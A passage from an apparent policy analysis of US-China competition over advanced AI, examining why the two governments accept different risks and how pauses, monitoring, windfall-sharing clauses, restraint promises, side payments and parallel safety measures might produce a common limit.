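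Analysts disagree about how easily this fear could change. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Xiao, in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026), accepts that no major power wants to fall behind but puts much of the blame on Washington for treating AI as a race. If Xiao is right, American leaders might accept less risk if they thought about AI differently, though talking about it differently will change little if the advantage of winning is as large as they say.

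Not all heads of American AI companies treat competition as decisive. Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown in September but warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. OpenAI's Sam Altman also slowed development and wrote that no amount of competitive pressure on America "should justify recklessness". Both companies were willing to give up speed, but the US government had made no such commitment.

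### Growth and domestic politics

Trump told the United Nations that the United States would encourage AI rather than rein it in. The Chinese spokesman who announced the dialogue in May spoke of promoting AI's development as well as improving its governance. Cai warned that governments should not use AI security as an excuse to restrict civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange. Both countries therefore have economic reasons to go ahead. But if Trump opposes regulation because he thinks it would slow growth without making AI safer, his objection rests partly on a belief about what regulation would achieve.

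There is less evidence on domestic politics, because leaders rarely say that they are rejecting safety measures to stay in power. Xiao suggests that treating China as a rival may help build political agreement within the United States, which would give American leaders a reason to sound tough. That might explain why Trump rejected international control in public while Bessent negotiated an incident channel, but this may also have been a sensible bargaining strategy.

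Siddiqui and colleagues found that Chinese rules focus especially on algorithms that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. For the Communist Party, keeping AI "under human control" may therefore include preventing it from weakening the Party's control. A government with that concern could be strict about chatbots that spread forbidden ideas and still accept a large risk from more powerful systems that it expects to strengthen its rule.

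### Distrust

Each government has accused the other side of acting in bad faith. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that before the May summit, the White House accused Chinese entities in a memo of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced American AI. China's national vulnerability database later identified what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and the Chinese company Alibaba banned its staff from using the model. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* (2026) reports that analysts consider such distrust a serious obstacle.

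Xiao criticises Washington for seeking to discuss shared dangers while expanding sanctions and export controls, and Beijing for requesting serious technical talks without having published a clear agenda for them by early September. These accusations make it harder for either government to trust the other to keep a promise to slow down. They are not direct evidence of cheating on an AI limit, because the two countries have not agreed on one.

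Distrust can keep two governments from slowing down even if they accept the same level of risk, like the two states in Roussel's model that both put the harm from a catastrophe at 5. In that case, a reliable way to check on each other could be enough to stop the race, even if neither government changed its goals or its view of how dangerous AI is.

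## Proposals for a common limit between states that accept different risks

States A and B agree that the risk of catastrophe is 10%, but A would rather go ahead and B would rather stop, so a way to check on each other is not enough. Several proposals could bring such states to a common limit without first getting them to share the same values.

The limit could be simple. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop AI short of superintelligence, and each could check compliance for itself. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a cap on the computing power used to train an AI system. Finding terms that both governments prefer to no deal is harder.

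### What the less worried state will accept

When every party must consent to an agreement, the party that wants it least decides how far it goes. The political scientist Arild Underdal called this the "law of the least ambitious program". *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (Hovi and Sprinz, 2006) points out that the law assumes decisions must be unanimous and the parties would otherwise act alone. Two states negotiating a first limit on AI meet both conditions, since neither can outvote the other and they have no earlier limit to fall back on.

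*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which two countries stop making AI more capable but continue safety research. At the start of the pause, one country is six months behind and would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen level. Both countries keep adding chips, so after two years it would need only 5.7 months. The leader must detect the secret work and restart its own development within that time, so monitoring has to become more intensive and more expensive as the pause goes on.

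In Gan's example, a race is worth 1 to each country, cooperation is worth 2.5 before monitoring costs, and a successful secret advance is worth 3.2. If the other country discovers the advance in time, both return to racing. A 32% chance of discovery is enough to deter cheating, because the expected value of cheating is then 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5. This is a modest standard for monitoring, since a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

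Let a be a country's gain from cooperating instead of racing (1.5), b its gain from cheating successfully instead of racing (2.2), m the price of monitoring (27), and w the number of months available to respond. If both countries have the same values, they will pay for enough monitoring only while

w ≥ m × ln(b/a) / a

which comes to about 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below that in month 18.9, and the pause then costs more to police than either country gains from it. The table shows how other assumptions change the date.

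| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which both would support the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

Matched safety research makes cheating less tempting because it makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable. Gan assumes that it cuts the risk of catastrophe under the pause from 10% to 6.8%.

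These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the countries' values and the cost of monitoring for illustration and assumed that both governments are risk-neutral. The dates also depend on the agreed probability of catastrophe from a race, which the example sets at 40%. At 28%, a figure from Gan's simulations, both countries would support the pause for only a few days, because they would gain too little from it. At 80%, they would support it only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, the leader would fear a race so much that it would keep waiting even after catching the follower cheating, so the risk of being caught would not deter the follower.

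The pause is also shorter if one country gains less from it. Gan assumes each country would get half the control over AI after a race. If the leader would get 55%, the follower gains less from cooperating and more from cheating, and the last month of the pause falls to 10.8. If the leader would get 60%, the last month falls to 2.9.

Gan assumes that both countries value survival equally, leaving aside any value they place on controlling AI. The next table applies Gan's formulas to unequal values to show what happens when one country minds catastrophe less than the other.

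| Value of survival to the leader | Value of survival to the follower | Last month of support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 18.9 |
| 1 | 2 | About 27 |
| 0.5 | 1 | About 16 |
| 1 | 0.5 | About 11 |

Making the leader more worried does not help the pause, because the follower is still just as tempted to cheat and will pay no more for monitoring. Making the follower more worried does help, because it then has less reason to cheat. If either country cares less about survival, the pause ends sooner, however worried the other is.

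### Sharing the winner's gains

If fear of coming second drives a government to accept more risk, a smaller winner's advantage should make it more careful. Tan, who argued that the cost of a shared catastrophe cancels out of the decision to race, suggests a "windfall clause", a treaty promise that the winner will give its rival a share of the gains from AI. The share needed to make the leader wait as long as a planner acting for both countries would is

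S = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

where π is the probability that the AI is safe, D is the cost of catastrophe to each country and I is the cost of deploying the AI. With I at 10 and a 15% risk, the follower must receive 37.5% if D is 100 and about 48% if D is 1,000. An equal split would remove the incentive to go first altogether.

A state that cares about the gap between itself and its rival may want more than 37.5%. With a k of 1 in Grieco's formula, dividing 100 units into 62.5 and 37.5 gives the two states utilities of 87.5 and 12.5. The gap in utility is 75, three times the 25-unit gap between their shares, and only an equal split eliminates it.

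Tan also thinks prize-sharing is needed to make verification safe. If a trailing state learns from inspections that its rival is about to finish, it may rush out an unsafe system to avoid defeat. A guaranteed share of the prize would give it a reason to wait.

The main objection to a windfall clause is that a winner powerful enough to dominate its rival could keep everything, so the clause would reassure a government only if it believed that the winner would still honor its promises. Money is also easier to divide than military power.

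### Promises not to exploit a lead

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could persuade rivals that it would not use advanced AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike. More speculatively, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

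Patell and Guest consider two problems with such promises especially serious for AI. The gains from dominating the world might far outweigh any penalty that seems severe today. Leaders' intentions can also change, because new people take office or because power changes those already there. Sacrifices meant to show good intentions prove little by themselves, since an aggressive government would make them too if they kept its rivals from attacking before its lead was decisive.

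But a promise can be useful without being fully credible. At an agreed 10% risk, State B is indifferent when holding back is worth 0 to it, and fear of falling behind had lowered that value from 40 to −20. If A keeping its promise would restore the value to 40, B needs to believe there is only a one-in-three chance that A will keep it. Patell and Guest likewise argue that rivals unsure of American intentions may need only some reassurance to keep them from starting a preventive war.

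### Paying the less worried state

Side payments could make up for a difference in risk tolerance without changing either government's attitude to risk. At an agreed 10%, going ahead is worth 80 to State A and holding back is worth 40, so A needs compensation worth more than 40 to stop. If A alone creates the 10% risk, B's position is worth −54 (0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 900) while A goes ahead and 40 if A stops. B would therefore give up as much as 94 to stop it. The two scales are not comparable, so a deal depends on finding something that A values at more than 40 on its scale and B values at less than 94 on its own. It might be money, access to a market or a concession in another dispute.

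*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals that offer countries access to AI technology or to the members' markets if they join a treaty. The Montreal Protocol on ozone similarly combined payments and trade restrictions. These incentives suit countries that are behind in AI, but the United States and China already have most of the technology they would be offered.

China wants advanced American chips, so looser export controls are an obvious concession, but more chips would also make a pause harder to police. In Gan's model, giving the follower as much computing power as the leader cuts the follower's initial catch-up time from 12 months to 4.4. The countries would then not support the pause even at the start unless monitoring became cheaper.

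Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, opposes such a trade for another reason. He thinks AI safety needs a sustained effort that a government will not make just to win a concession. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also want to keep export controls out of the safety talks. Their case is strong for safety research and testing, where a reluctant government could do poor work without anyone noticing, but weaker for a cap on computing power, because inspectors can count chips whatever the government's motives.

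Payments also give governments a reason to exaggerate their willingness to take risks. In the mathematician John Nash's model of bargaining, two sides choose the division that gives the largest product of their gains in utility. Suppose they are dividing $100. The first side's utility is proportional to its share, while the second side is risk averse and its utility is the square root of its share. The first side gets about $67 and the second about $33. If the second side could convincingly pretend to be as tolerant of risk as the first, it would get $50. Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, found that a risk-averse side does best by claiming not to be risk averse at all.

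A government might therefore tell its rival that catastrophe is likely, to make the rival slow down, while pretending to accept the risk itself. To make this pretence believable, it might speed up its AI programme, which would increase the danger that the payment was supposed to remove. The bluff could also fail. If A demanded so much that B would have to give up more than 94, B would refuse and A would go ahead, although both might have preferred a deal with a smaller payment. Paying only for verified restraint would stop A from taking the money and racing anyway, but it would not reveal the smallest payment A would accept.

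### Leaving domestic control alone

A government worried about its hold on power may reject a limit that lets foreigners decide how it governs. A cap on training would avoid much of this problem because it would not regulate what AI systems say, so China could keep its censorship and the United States could keep its protections for free speech. Finke warns that governments are more likely to break a treaty that takes away too much of their sovereignty. For the same reason, he would have a new organisation propose the conditions for lifting the limit and require governments to agree to them, rather than let a council of experts decide alone when AI had become safe enough.

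Some restraint measures could also reassure a ruling party that fears foreign interference. American presidents can sometimes delay telling Congress about secret operations to influence politics abroad. Patell and Guest suggest stricter reporting rules, which would make it harder for a president to use advanced AI for such operations without Congress knowing.

A government cannot prove it has no secret data centres without letting others look for them. Patell and Guest expect this to require fairly intrusive tracking of chips. Gan's model counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the security risk of opening sensitive sites to a rival. A government that fears inspections would therefore support a pause for less time than his model suggests. Promises of non-interference also do not help a leader who needs rapid growth or a visible lead in AI to stay in office.

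### Early benefits and review dates

Leaders with short time horizons need some of the benefits of a pause to arrive soon. In Gan's example, 0.6 of the 1.5 that each country gains from cooperating comes from spending less on AI development, and this saving does not depend on avoiding a distant disaster. Finke also expects that people could keep using AI systems at least as powerful as today's. But a short horizon also makes cheating more attractive, because a country cares less about being caught later. Gan notes that discounting would therefore require more monitoring.

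A fixed term can make a limit easier to accept than a permanent ban. Finke recommends five years, with a possible two-year extension if the governments cannot agree on conditions for relaxing the limit. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could withdraw with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time in which a large AI data centre has been built. The 1991 START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons is a precedent, with a 15-year term, a possible five-year extension and six months' notice.

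Finke's own objection is that AI developers who expect the limit to lapse would spend its last months preparing to race. Five years is also more than three times the 18.9 months in Gan's main example. A five-year pause might need cheaper monitoring or stricter deadlines for detecting a breach as time went on.

The states would also return to their original disagreement when they reviewed the limit. Suppose both put the risk at 40% when the limit began, and safety research then cut the risk by a tenth each year. The risk would fall to A's break-even level of 30% after about three years and to B's 6% after about 18. At a five-year review the agreed risk would be about 24%, so A would want to lift the limit and B would want to keep it.

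### Safety measures in parallel

Governments can also reduce the danger without a common limit. Sheehan proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which the United States and China each make their own AI safer for their own security, whatever the other does. They would share warnings and ways to test for dangerous capabilities, but neither would have to trust the other or agree on an acceptable risk. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) similarly want the United States to improve safety both alone and with others.

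Each country has a selfish reason to share safety research, because a rival that lost control of its AI would endanger everyone. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that sharing this research might also make AI more capable or help a rival catch up. Sheehan would weigh each technique's effect on safety against its effect on capability. He thinks the United States would probably want even its adversaries to use a technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable.

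A more serious objection is that one country's safety rules can increase the total danger. In Gan's simulations, a full-speed race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. If the leader alone slows down to keep its monthly risk under a ceiling, its own AI becomes safer, but the total risk rises to 97%. The ceiling slows the leader most when AI is most capable, which lets the follower catch up and adds a second dangerous system. If the leader instead moves computing power from customers to safety research, raising its share from 5% to 25%, the total risk falls to 57% and the leader keeps its full lead. Parallel action therefore works best when it makes AI safer without slowing it down. Sheehan accepts that such modest measures may not be enough.

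### Agreement without shared reasons

Two governments can also agree on a specific measure for different reasons. Sunstein calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement". The 2024 American and Chinese statement on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons is an example. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither government made its own restraint depend on the other's. The two governments negotiated when and how to announce the policy, but each had its own reasons for adopting it.

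States A and B could support the same rule about nuclear weapons even though A would accept a 30% risk of AI catastrophe and B only 6%. They might even agree to cap training, if B wanted to prevent a catastrophe and A wanted to save money or stop a rival from catching up.

However, governments will most easily agree on measures they would have taken anyway, such as the promises of human control at the 2026 summits, and these may do little to reduce the risk. Governments that agree for different reasons also have little to guide them when circumstances change. If researchers found that a system trained within the cap was dangerous, B would want to lower the cap, but A might see no reason to if it had signed only to save money.
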